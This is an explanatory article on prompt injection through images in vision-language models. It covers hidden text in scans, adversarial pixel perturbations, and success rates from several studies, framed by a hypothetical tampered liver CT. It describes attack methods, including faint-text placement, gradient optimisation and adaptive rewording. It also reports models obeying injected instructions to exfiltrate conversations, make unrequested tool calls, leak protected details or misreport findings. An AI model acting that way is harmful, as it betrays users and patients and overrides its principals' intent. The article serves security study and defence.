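# Prompt injection through images in vision-language models, and what it does to automated reports

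## What is prompt injection through an image?

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions inside the material a language model is supposed to work on. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and a sentence on the page addressed to the model makes it write the summary the page's author wanted. Since 2023 people have done the same with images. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a typed request and produces text. It can read words in a photograph or scan, and it can also react to pixel patterns in which a person sees no words. In both cases the attacker changes only the image, not the model or the request.

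In a hypothetical case, a hospital sends a VLM a CT image of a liver with a tumour and asks it to describe the organ and anything abnormal. Someone has added text to the image's black margin, in a grey barely lighter than the background, telling the model to call the liver healthy. The scan looks ordinary on the radiologist's screen. The model's report names the right organ and follows the hospital's template, but it describes a healthy liver. The attacker did not break into the model or change the hospital's typed request.

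### From pixels to a report

The model rarely receives the image file as the hospital stored it. Software first resizes the image to dimensions the model accepts, and may also crop or compress it. Because of this preprocessing, the image the model receives (the model view) can differ from the image on the radiologist's screen (the presentation view).

A component called the vision encoder then cuts the image into square patches. If the image is 336 by 336 pixels and each patch is 14 by 14, there are 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers called a visual token, which also reflects what surrounds the patch. A line of text 14 pixels high and 210 pixels long, aligned with the grid, would fill 15 patches, under 3% of the image. The encoder passes on those 15 tokens in the same way as the tokens that cover the tumour.

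The language model can't use the encoder's numbers directly, because the two generally represent things differently. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, a projection module that converts each visual token into the format the language model uses for pieces of words. In LLaVA, an open model that many early experiments used, the projection is a single matrix. The system then joins the converted visual tokens and the tokens of the typed request into one sequence. With a 40-token request, the language model receives 616 tokens.

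From there the model writes one token at a time. Treating tokens as words for simplicity, the probability of a whole report is a product:

P(report | request, image) = P(word 1 | request, image) × P(word 2 | word 1, request, image) × …

The model uses both the image and everything it has already written to predict each word. If a report begins by describing a healthy liver, that description becomes part of the input for the next word.

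Words inside a picture enter this sequence as visual features rather than typed text, and the language model has learned, with varying success, to treat those features as words. A filter that searches the typed request for suspicious phrases would therefore find nothing wrong in the liver case.

### Why the picture's orders can count as orders

Chat systems label each message as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and the software can identify exactly which positions in the sequence hold visual tokens. But the software has no mechanism that forces the language model to treat those positions only as material to describe, never as instructions to follow. Training doesn't enforce this by itself either. According to Yang and colleagues, the training objective rewards the model for producing the right answer from the image and request together, which pushes it to combine the two.

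OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, ranks sources of instructions by authority. Images are at the bottom, under the heading "No Authority", together with tool outputs and quoted text. The model should ignore instructions in these sources unless an instruction with higher authority delegates authority to them. The document says that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the ranking as one the model "is instructed to prioritize", so the ranking's effect depends on whether the model has learned to follow it.

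The exception for delegated authority is hard to drop because users sometimes reasonably ask a model to follow text in an image, such as the directions on a photographed worksheet. A complete ban on obeying text in images would prevent this, so the model has to work out from context what the user meant.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that language models infer who is speaking mostly from how a passage sounds, even when its label indicates a different speaker. The paper did not test images, so applying the result to them is a guess, though a plausible one. Most plain commands planted in web pages still failed in the paper's tests. All but one of the models followed them in 0–2% of attempts, and the exception followed them in 26%.

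### Instructions, false captions, pixel patterns and jailbreaks

The faint line in the liver scan is an injected instruction, which is image content that directs the model to do or write something. A caption that reads like a colleague's note and states that a biopsy found the mass benign would instead be false evidence. A model that relied on it would make an error while doing exactly what the user asked, which was to interpret the picture. Teaching a model to disregard orders in images would not help, because the caption contains none. The hospital also could not have the model disregard all text, since it probably wants the patient label and the scale bar read.

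An adversarial perturbation is a set of small pixel changes that an attacker computes to shift a model's output. It contains no readable words. In the classic version, a classifier assigns an image x to category y, and the attacker looks for a small change δ that makes the classifier assign x + δ to a different category the attacker has chosen. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes perturbations, which attack the part of the system that processes images, from prompt injections, which attack the part that processes language.

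The distinction between perturbations and instructions has not held up well. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023), a computed pixel pattern makes the model follow an instruction. Yang and colleagues use such a pattern to change which task the model treats as the user's. It seems better to use "perturbation" for the carrier and "instruction" for its effect on the model. An image can then involve both, and image prompt injection covers both readable words and pixel patterns.

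Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to make the model produce something its maker has forbidden. In prompt injection, the attacker is whoever tampered with the input, and the user is the victim. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. The distinction matters because much safety training targets harmful output, such as instructions for building a weapon. A sentence describing a healthy liver contains nothing that such training teaches a model to refuse, and it is harmful only when the scan shows a diseased one.

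### Who can reach the image

Prompt injection is easiest for an attacker who made the image. A job applicant controls every pixel of their own CV, and a supplier controls the scan of an invoice. The attacker still has to guess that a VLM will process the file and roughly what the user will ask, but the request is often just to describe or summarise it.

A sender can do much the same with a picture that somebody else made. Bagdasaryan and colleagues list marketing emails, attachments and websites that an advertisement lures the victim to as ways to deliver the picture. Because the user then uploads it, the attack can reach even a chatbot with no internet connection. The attacker sees neither the user's question nor the model's answer, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues prepared their images using a set of plausible questions.

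Hospitals are also exposed through images made elsewhere. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) put text into cancer images and measured how often models then missed the tumour. They point out that hospitals routinely take in images from outside imaging providers, either through a server or on a disc, which may have no protection at all. Someone at the provider knows what kind of scan it is and may well know what it shows. To attack the model, they don't need access to it, and they need to know little about the hospital's request, because it will nearly always be some form of "report the findings".

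An attacker can also alter the image on its way to the company that runs the model. Clusmann and colleagues note that a malicious browser extension would be enough to change what a hospital sends through a web page. The attacker could also see the typed request and rewrite that instead. If they alter the image, the hospital's stored copy stays clean, so a later search of its archive for hidden text would find nothing. Comparing the report with the original scan would still expose the mismatch.

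### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

Researchers classify attacks by the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and can calculate how changing any pixel would affect the output. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed this access and called it realistic because developers release even leading models openly. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

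An attacker who does not have the target model's weights can compute a perturbation on a public model, and it may also work on the target, in which case the attack is said to transfer. Yang and colleagues built their images this way and report that 66.36% of attempts made the target carry out the attacker's task, about 49 percentage points above the average of four earlier methods. However, their attacker knew the original image and the exact wording of the user's request, which is more than the sender of an email would usually know.

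That 66.36% is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Studies define the goal differently, so the figures are easy to misread. Nagaraja and colleagues count an attempt as successful when the output matches the text that the attacker demanded. They reached up to 64% on GPT-4-turbo with text that blends into the background. Their queries contained only the image, so the model had no user instruction to follow instead of the injected one. Clusmann and colleagues instead measure how much the attack raises the rate at which a model misses lesions, by subtracting the rate without it from the rate with it.

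A small invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Two models each report on ten scans, all of which show a tumour. The attacker's text is an instruction to write one exact sentence declaring the organ healthy.

| | Tumours missed without the text | Tumours missed with it | Reports containing the exact sentence | ASR as rise in misses | ASR as exact obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
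| Model A | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 50% | 40% |
| Model B | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 40% | 100% |

Model A leaves out three tumours without using the attacker's sentence. The injected text may have caused these omissions, though the model might have missed some of the tumours anyway. Model B repeats the attacker's sentence every time, but it was already missing six tumours, so the attack could add at most four misses. Model A is more vulnerable when measured by the rise in misses, while Model B is far more vulnerable when measured by how often it repeats the sentence.

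Clusmann and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of 67% for GPT-4o, which is the 89% of lesions missed with the attack minus the 22% missed without it. A doctor relying on the attacked reports would still have had 89% of lesions missed. They also counted an answer as harmless if it listed no pathologies but included a note that they had been ignored as instructed. A measure of whether the model followed the injected instruction could count the same answer as a successful attack.

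### The demonstrations of 2023

In early prompt injection, users typed the injected instructions into a chatbot themselves. Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants text where a model will later retrieve it. They demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and argued that such applications "blur the line between data and instructions". Their paper also includes an image with injected text that made LLaVA misclassify the image. To their knowledge, this was the first visual prompt injection.

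In July 2023 Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the other method, adding computed patterns to images and sound recordings, to attack two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Some of their inputs made the model output text chosen by the attacker, such as a phishing message. Others made its first reply contain an instruction, which it then followed for the rest of the conversation while still answering questions about the picture. These were proofs of concept, and the researchers reported no success rates. The attacks were not especially stealthy, because the instruction was visible in the first reply and the researchers set no limit on how much they changed the image.

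They had first tried plain written words, which did not work on these two models. That result is slightly at odds with the LLaVA example from Greshake and colleagues, but a single success and a failure reported without numbers are not much evidence either way. The most likely explanation is that open models of the time read text in images poorly.

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, read text in images well. In *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, Willison (2023) first showed it correctly reading a pumpkin's weight from a photograph of a digital scale. He then described three attacks that other people carried out that October, none of which needed a computed pattern. An image by Meet Patel contained visible text telling the model to greet the user instead of describing the picture, and it did. Johann Rehberger put instructions in a cartoon robot's speech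 bubbles, and the model sent an encoded version of the preceding conversation to a server he controlled. Riley Goodside uploaded a white square with barely visible off-white writing and asked what it said. GPT-4V replied that it didn't know and mentioned a sale at a cosmetics shop, as the hidden writing had instructed.

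## How do words in an image come to steer a model?

GPT-4V had to do two things before it could mention the cosmetics sale in Goodside's white square. It had to read the off-white letters, and it had to act on them instead of just reporting that they were there. Every injected instruction depends on both steps, so a rough formula for an attack is:

P(success) = P(model reads the text) × P(model follows the text | it has read it)

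Suppose a model reads the text in 95% of images and follows the instructions in 10% of those it reads. The attack then works 9.5% of the time. Making the text perfectly legible would raise that only to 10%, so the attacker would gain far more from better wording.

### Reading without obeying

Researchers can easily test reading by asking the model what the text says. To test the second step, *Text as Images* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2023) took questions that users normally type and printed them under the picture instead. On one set of questions about photographs, the open model Qwen-VL-Chat answered 57% correctly when they were typed and almost none when they were printed. Adding a short typed line that asked the model to answer the printed question raised the score to 31%. Qwen-VL-Chat could evidently read many of the printed questions, but without the typed line it didn't treat them as questions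 to answer.

Part of that rise may come from the typed line's request for a one-word answer, which suits this benchmark's marking. On a second benchmark, which accepts longer answers, a typed line still roughly doubled the score. Li and colleagues also trained a model built much like LLaVA on 846,000 examples with the question inside the picture. It got 52% of the printed photograph questions right, while the LLaVA model of the same size, the smaller version, had scored zero. A model can therefore learn to follow printed text, and developers have good reason to teach it to do so if they want it to help with photographed worksheets.

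Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, tested both steps on the same photograph of a tiger, using an easy task and a hard one. In both tasks, the typed question was what the image showed. In the easy task, the image contained a written instruction to give a greeting instead of a description. In the hard task, the instruction was to answer as if the animal were a cat. As a control, Zhu also asked each model what text was on the image.

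| Models | Reported the text | Gave the greeting | Described a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 3B, Qwen-VL 7B, MiniGPT 13B, LLaVA 8B, 13B and 32B | Yes | No | No |
| LLaVA 72B, Qwen-VL-Max | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The figures after the names are billions of weights. Every model could read the line, but most ignored it. Zhu concludes that the ability to follow it grows with size. The evidence is thin because it comes from one photograph, with one yes-or-no result per model, and the LLaVA models came from several releases, so they differed in more than size. Even so, a small model that ignores the line is probably just bad at following instructions. Its maker can't count that as a defence, because the next, more capable version may well obey.

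Zhu then ran a larger experiment on the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA. For each of 500 photographs, the model had to pick the breed of the cat or dog from four options, and the injected line was an instruction to name one particular wrong breed. Each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, and Zhu limited the change to any of these values to at most ε, so that max |x′ − x| ≤ ε, where x is the original image and x′ is the altered one.

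| Largest allowed change (ε) | Wrong answers | Named the attacker's breed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.0% | – |
| 8 of 255 | 41.2% | 37.6% |
| 16 of 255 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 32 of 255 | 77.0% | 76.6% |

These are the best results from several font sizes and numbers of repetitions, so an attacker who had to guess the settings would do somewhat worse. Nearly all the wrong answers under attack named the attacker's chosen breed. Adversarial perturbations that Zhu computed using a smaller model led to the chosen breed in at most 12.6% of cases.

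### Two requests at once

In the breed experiment, the injected line answered the question the user had asked. An attacker often wants the model to do a different task, so the line has to override the user's request. In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) tested this on 500 pictures. They typed one task about each picture and wrote a different task in a white margin above it. An attempt succeeded only if the model dropped the typed task and did the other one correctly. GPT-4V switched tasks in 17.0% of cases and got 92.9% of those right, for a success rate of 15.8%. An early Gemini model reached 6.6%, and three open models stayed below 2%.

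Models that read text better were also easier to hijack. The correlation between reading accuracy and attack success was 0.86, though with only five models this is suggestive at best. Poor reading can't explain all the failed attacks. GPT-4V read text in the margins well, but it switched tasks more often when Kimura and colleagues typed the attacker's words into the request than when they drew them in the image.

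Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, looked for this competition inside an open model, Qwen2-VL-7B. They recorded its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, once with the answer to the user's request included and once with the answer to the attacker's. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with close to 100% accuracy in most layers. But because each recording included a finished answer, the classifier may only have detected which answer it was.

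Their second experiment is more convincing. The classifier supplies a direction v that points from following the user towards following the attacker. While the model was writing, the researchers added a multiple of v to the activations a of one layer:

a′ = a + αv

The model carried out the injected instruction more often when α was positive and less often when it was negative. When α was negative enough, the model never carried out the instruction, but it also answered the user's own questions less well than it did without an attack. The image and its text stayed the same throughout, so whether this model followed the text depended on something the researchers could change without making the text harder to read.

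### Size, contrast and position

The attacker in the liver case wants text that the model reads and the radiologist overlooks. Larger, darker letters are easier for the model to read but also easier for the radiologist to notice. When Nagaraja and colleagues put instructions in bright purple text on photographs, GPT-4-turbo followed them 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the wording. They then tested the most effective wordings at five small font sizes. From the smallest size to the largest, the success rates were 0%, 1%, 10%, 27% and 38%.

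Contrast had a similar effect. In the version that reached 64%, the text was slightly brighter than the surface behind it. When the text exactly matched the average colour of that surface, the rate fell to 18%. It probably stayed above zero only because real surfaces are uneven, so parts of the letters still stood out. Blending each pixel of the text separately into the picture lowered the rate to 10% or less, apparently because the letters lost their outlines.

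At the lowest contrast, a middle font size worked best for the attacker. The success rate of a single line of text in Zhu's photographs rose from 4.8% at the smallest size to 26.6% at a middle one, then fell to 17.4% at the largest. Faint letters need an even background, and a large line needs more of it than most photographs have. The black margin of a CT image and the white margin of a scanned page both have plenty of even background.

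Neither paper reports asking people whether they noticed the text, so "hidden" here means that the text had low contrast or that the researchers considered it hard to see. Judging by eye what a model will read is also risky. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues made 300 images in which thin, sharp outlines spell one phrase and soft shading in the same place spells another. Ten participants, who each saw part of the set, read both phrases in 96% of images. Six recent commercial models read the sharp phrase in 80% to 99.7% of images and the soft one in 1% at most, even when the typed request explained where to look. In versions 64 pixels wide, the outlines disappeared for both people and models, and the models read the soft phrase in at least 93% of images.

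In this study, people saw more than the models did, which is the opposite of what an attacker needs. The study also used only one style of lettering. Still, someone checking an image for injected text can't assume that the words they notice first are the ones the model read.

### One hundred document questions

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test so far. It used 100 scanned documents, each with a question that a user might really ask about it. The user typed the question, and the attacker could only add a line of text to the image. The model could also call a software tool, such as one for paying a bill, but was told to do so only if the user's request required it. The attacker wanted the model to call the tool.

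An attempt succeeded only if the model named the right tool, filled in every detail as the attacker specified, and used the format the software would execute. If the model merely announced that it would call the tool, or wrote the call as ordinary program code, the attempt failed.

Plain-language instructions in the image produced the call in 18% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9% on GPT-5.5 and none on Claude Opus 4.7. Chen and colleagues then used an adaptive attack, in which another language model repeatedly rewords the instruction based on the target's answers and asks the target to add to its answer to the user instead of changing tasks. This produced the exact call in 47% of cases on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and in 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

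Those percentages are the share of the 100 tasks for which the search found a line that worked, not the odds for a single image. The search could send the target up to 1,600 images per task. Someone who emails a picture to a stranger can't search this way, because they get one attempt and never see the model's reply. Without the search, the same kind of line succeeded in 4% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7, 6% on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

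The transfer results are closer to that situation. Lines optimised against Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact call in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers kept the model the same but moved each line to another document with a different question, the rates were 30% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They didn't report what happens when both the model and the question are new. Many real attackers would face that case, though an attacker who targets a hospital can guess the question.

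Chen and colleagues also changed the appearance of the line, with these effects on the tool-call rate:

| Appearance of the line | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the page, full width, high contrast | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Centre of the page | 18% | 0% | 63% |
| Left side | 1% | 14% | 36% |
| Right side | 7% | 6% | 45% |
| Smallest font | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| Background strip almost the colour of the page | 0% | 0% | 77% |

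On Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the attacker has to choose between hiding the line and having it work, but on Gemini 3.1 Pro the least conspicuous version worked almost as well as the most conspicuous one. A hospital therefore can't rely on this trade-off for protection unless it knows how its own model behaves. Compression, resizing, warnings and OCR filters all weakened the attack on some models, but none of them brought the attack's success rate close to zero on all three.

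Plain instructions failed even though the models read text well. The researchers suggest this may be because developers train models to follow instructions mostly through typed text, so a model treats words in an image as part of the document. OpenAI's rules have called for the same treatment since their first version in 2024, which thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

Protection against injected instructions is patchy. In a simulated chat channel run by OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can act on its owner's computer, typed injections never succeeded against GPT-5.5 on their own, but a typed message paired with an optimised image succeeded in 90% of cases. The typed text was wrapped in warnings about untrusted content, which may partly explain why it failed without the image. In the document tests, Chen and colleagues placed the image in the user's own message. They expect the attack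 to succeed less often when software passes the image to the model as a tool's output, because developers train models to give such output less weight, but they did not test this.

### Is image injection easy or hard?

Chen and colleagues say practical image injection is harder than earlier work suggests. Several earlier papers do make it sound easy. Zhu calls the method simple yet effective, and Nagaraja and colleagues say theirs can reliably manipulate a model's output. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 306 imitation web pages and messages containing malicious instructions. On some platforms, agents that control a whole computer were deceived in up to 51% of cases, and agents that only use a browser in up to 100%.

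These studies asked different things of different models:

| Study | User's request | Attacker's goal | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagaraja and colleagues | None | A set phrase | GPT-4-turbo | 73–100% with bright text, up to 64% with faint text |
| Zhu | Name the breed | A particular wrong breed | LLaVA 72B | Up to 76.6% |
| Kimura and colleagues | A task about the picture | Another task about the same picture | GPT-4V | 15.8% |
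| Cao and colleagues | A task on a website or in messages | A harmful action or a data leak | Eight agents | Up to 51% or 100%, by type of agent |
| Chen and colleagues, plain instructions | A question about a document | An exact tool call | Three commercial models | 0–18% |
| Chen and colleagues, adaptive attack | The same | The same | The same | 47–85% |

The user's request explains much of why some injections succeed and others fail. GPT-4-turbo received no user request that could compete with the text in the image. LLaVA did receive a request, but the injected line offered an answer to it, so the model could follow the attacker while appearing to serve the user. Cao and colleagues likewise found that agents were more likely to adopt a malicious task when it was related to what the user wanted. In 2024, when GPT-4V had to drop one task for another, plain text in the image succeeded only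 15.8% of the time. That rate is close to the best plain-text result on the 2026 models, so it seems unlikely that image injection was once easy and became hard as models improved.

The success of an attack also depends on the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues ran a second test on the same documents and questions, in which the attacker tried to extract a private detail from the developer's instructions to the model. The adaptive attack succeeded in 90% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7 and 99% on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% to 85% when the goal was a tool call. An exact call therefore seems harder to get, at least with this attack. With plain instructions, however, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made some of the tool calls but never revealed the private detail, which the developer had told them to protect.

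Models also differ widely. The same plain instructions produced the tool call in 24% of cases on one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and never on another, Qwen3-VL-32B. A percentage for image injection therefore means little without the name of the model.

None of this fully explains the high success rates that Cao and colleagues reported, because their agents had real tasks and their attackers had ambitious goals. One reason for the high rates is that the malicious text was also in the code of the web pages. Browser agents that work from the code received it as ordinary text, so the 100% is not good evidence about images. The 51% is a fairer comparison, because many agents that control a computer work from screenshots. Chen and colleagues imitated this attack for their plain-language test, but they put the instruction on a scanned document instead of in pop-ups, chat messages and emails. An instruction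 is less out of place on a web page, where an agent has to act on some of what it sees. The 18% may therefore understate what the original attack would do to the newer models. We can only guess how much each cause contributes, because nobody has tested one set of images with and without a competing request, for easy and hard goals, on old and new models.

### Tilting a judgement

In the liver case, any report that leaves out the tumour serves the attacker's purpose, so the attack doesn't have to produce a tool call or an exact sentence. Suppose, for illustration, that a model under attack has a 98% chance of getting each token of a 30-token tool call right. The chance that the whole call is right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If the attacker only needs the model to write "normal" instead of "abnormal", just one token has to be right, and the chance is 98%. This calculation treats tokens as independent,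 which they are not, but an attack that needs a long, exact output can still fail at many more points.

Misleading words in an image can also shift a model's judgement without giving an order, by acting as false evidence, like the caption about a benign biopsy. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM, in which misleading text in real scenes reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

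However, falsifying a report can be harder than adding something irrelevant, because the model has to contradict what the image shows. The 72-billion-weight LLaVA followed an instruction in the image to give the greeting, but not one to call the tiger a cat. Yet the same model named the wrong breed in up to 76.6% of Zhu's photographs, probably because many breeds look alike and it only had to choose from a list, whereas a tiger is unmistakable. If that is right, it should be easier to make a model deny a small or doubtful lesion than a large tumour.

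Low tool-call rates are therefore weak evidence that reports are safe. When Chen and colleagues counted a failure, the model may have ignored the injected line, or it may have attempted the call and got one detail wrong. In the second case, the software would reject the call or do something the attacker hadn't intended. A similar slip in a radiology report would make no difference to the attacker, because the wrong finding would still be there. To learn how exposed its reports are, a hospital has to compare the findings with and without the injected text, as Clusmann and colleagues did when they counted missed lesions.

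## How can an image steer a model without readable words?

In an adversarial perturbation, the attacker makes a great many pixels slightly lighter or darker, choosing the changes so that the visual tokens lead the language model to a different report. Software that reads all the text in a scan could find the faint line of text in the liver case, but it would miss a perturbation, which contains no letters.

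### Searching for the right pixels

To find the changes, the attacker solves this problem:

choose δ to maximise P(y* | x + δ, p), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The original image x is a list of red, green and blue values, 338,688 of them for an image of 336 by 336 pixels. The perturbation δ is a list of the same length, and δᵢ is the amount the attacker adds to the i-th value. The typed request is p, and y* is the text the attacker wants, for example "The liver is normal." P is the probability that the model writes y* given the altered image and the request. Because P is a product with one factor per word, researchers usually maximise its logarithm, which is a sum and easier to work with.

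The limit ε keeps the picture looking like the original. With ε = 8, a mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. Papers write this limit as 8/255.

There are too many possible δ to try them all, so the attacker uses the gradient, a list with one number for each value in the image. Each number is how fast the log-probability of y* would rise if that value increased slightly. The attacker moves each value a little in the direction that raises this log-probability, trims any change larger than ε back to ε, and calculates the gradient again for the new image. Current attacks repeat these steps hundreds of times.

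Suppose moving one value by one level in the helpful direction multiplies the odds of the word "normal" by only 1.000002. Moving all 338,688 values by 8 levels in their helpful directions would multiply the odds by more than 200. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the odds would typically change by about 1%. Real models don't respond this evenly, but the arithmetic shows why a computed pattern can succeed where ordinary image noise of the same strength has little effect.

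The attacker normally needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient, because the software works backwards from the output through every layer. Someone who can only send images and read answers could estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time, but a single step would take 338,688 queries, and the service would have to reveal its probabilities. More efficient methods need fewer queries, but still many. Most attackers without the weights therefore rely on transfer from a public model.

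An attacker may need only the vision encoder of a public model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that calculates gradients through the encoder alone, without using the much larger language model. This matters because developers often reuse public encoders. LLaVA, for instance, uses CLIP, which OpenAI released.

### Image Hijacks

Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not limit the pixel changes or report success rates in their attacks on LLaVA. Bailey, Ong and colleagues did both in *Image Hijacks* (2023). To make one image work whatever the user typed, they maximised the log-probability of the attacker's output summed over a large collection of typed requests, then tested the image on requests outside that collection.

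Researchers tried to use images to steer LLaVA toward several goals. One was to make it reply with a fixed sentence containing a web link, and an attempt counted as a success only if the reply matched exactly. Another was to make it write a command that would email the user's message to the attacker. A third was to make it answer questions as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

| Largest allowed change (ε) | Fixed sentence | Email command | False belief |
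|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 of 255 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8 of 255 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16 of 255 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32 of 255 | 100% | 96% | 40% |

The fixed sentence never worked at a pixel-change limit of 2 but nearly always worked at a limit of 4. The false belief was much harder to produce. To succeed, the image had to change many different answers consistently, including one about which river runs past the tower. Even with no limit on the pixel changes, the success rate reached only 85%. The test had only 20 questions, so the 5% rate represents a single answer.

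A report generator gets nearly the same request every time, so a fixed text declaring the scan normal could be enough for an attacker. Judging by these figures, that is the easy case if the attacker has the model's weights. A stock paragraph might look odd as the answer to a specific question, but many normal radiology reports are close to boilerplate.

Bailey and colleagues also confined the changes to a square 60 pixels wide, about 7% of the image, and the model still produced the exact sentence in 95% of cases. They set no limit on the changes inside the square, so a person would see the square. The attack failed completely when the square was 40 pixels wide.

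Images made for LLaVA never produced the sentence on BLIP-2, another open model, and images made for BLIP-2 never produced it on LLaVA. The researchers then computed a single image on LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP, together. It produced the sentence in 99.8% of cases on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but in 0% on BLIP-2. It did make the sentence somewhat more probable on BLIP-2, so they suggested that computing an image on more models might eventually make it work on models outside that set.

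### Changing the question through the picture

The cross-modal attack that Yang and colleagues published in May 2026 is more ambitious because it aims to make the model answer a different question from the one the user asked. For example, the user might ask whether any cutlery is visible in a photograph, while the attacker wants the model to answer as though asked which animal is in the picture, and to say that it is a sheep. The attacker changes only the image, by at most about 16/255 on average, with larger changes allowed in the part that carries its main content.

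One part of their objective is the formula above, with the sheep answer as y*. The other part uses the model's activations. The researchers record these when the model is given a real picture of a sheep and the question about the animal, then adjust the perturbed photograph until it produces similar activations with the cutlery question. They match activations in the middle layers, where their tests suggested that the model combines the image with the request. The choice of layers seems to have mattered little, though. On one target, attacks aimed at the middle layers succeeded in 90.2% of cases, compared with 89.2% for early layers and 87.3% for the last ones.

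On the model used to compute the image, the attack succeeded in 99.24% of cases on average. The researchers then tested whether it transferred to six open models, using 500 images from each of three collections. The answer the attacker wanted was a sheep in one collection, a cat in another and a phone in the third.

| Target model | Sheep | Cat | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 96.1% | 93.2% | 81.4% |
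| BLIVA | 91.2% | 94.2% | 88.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 90.6% | 94.2% | 82.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna) | 90.2% | 69.9% | 51.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 28.4% | 27.2% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.8% | 29.4% | 20.6% |

These figures average 66.36%, the headline result, but the attack rarely worked on Qwen2.5-VL, even though the researchers computed those images on its predecessor, Qwen2-VL. It worked more often on MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and BLIVA, which all build on the vision encoder that BLIP-2 uses, so an image computed on one of them is processed by much the same encoder in the others. Yang and colleagues observe that transfer is stronger between models with similar architectures.

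The table also shows the best source model for each target. An attacker who can't test on the target has to guess which one that is, and a bad guess makes the attack much less likely to work. Sheep images computed on InstructBLIP worked on BLIP-2 in 23.5% of cases and on the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 in 3.9%. The lead of 49 percentage points over earlier methods is measured against the average of four methods, one of which almost never worked. The lead over the best of the four, which averaged 40.7%, is smaller.

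At a limit of 8/255, the attack still succeeded on more than 70% of images for every target model in that test. Qwen2.5-VL can't have been one of those targets, because images from the same source model had worked on it less than 8% of the time even at the higher limit. Yang and colleagues didn't test any commercial models. They also list as a limitation that the attack depends on particular typed requests, though a hospital's request is easier to guess than most.

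### Failed transfer to commercial models

Chen and colleagues compared ways of making models call a tool or reveal a private detail, including three attacks that compute perturbations on public models. They ran the comparison on the same three commercial models as before and three open ones.

ARE, an existing method that uses four versions of CLIP, never succeeded on any of them. Chen and colleagues suspected that CLIP's low image resolution might be the cause, so they built a stronger attack, TransferEns, on three recent open VLMs that accept larger images. It also scored 0% everywhere. Neither method limited how much it could change the pixels, so a tight ε can't explain the failures. The commercial models' secrecy can't explain them either, because TransferEns used the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and still failed on the 32-billion-parameter one.

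The third method, CoTTA, makes the image's encoding resemble that of a picture containing the attacker's instruction as text. It made Gemini 3.1 Pro call the tool in 10% of cases, but succeeded in at most 1% anywhere else. Chen and colleagues describe CoTTA as a gradient method but elsewhere group it with attacks that write instructions in the image, so the pixel pattern alone may not explain the 10%.

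They attribute the failures to the number of possible outputs. A classifier with K categories has K possible outputs, while a VLM with a vocabulary of N tokens has Nᴸ possible outputs of length L, or about 10¹⁴¹ for 50,000 tokens and a length of 30. An attack on a classifier only has to push the image across one decision boundary, but an attack on a VLM has to produce one particular string while the user's request pulls the model towards a different answer.

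The number of tokens an image must get right matters mainly when the image is used on a model other than the one it was computed for. On the original model, Bailey and colleagues got an exact sentence 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues note that models differ in how they split text into tokens, format conversations and choose each word. A perturbation that relies on how one model does these things can therefore fail at any token on another.

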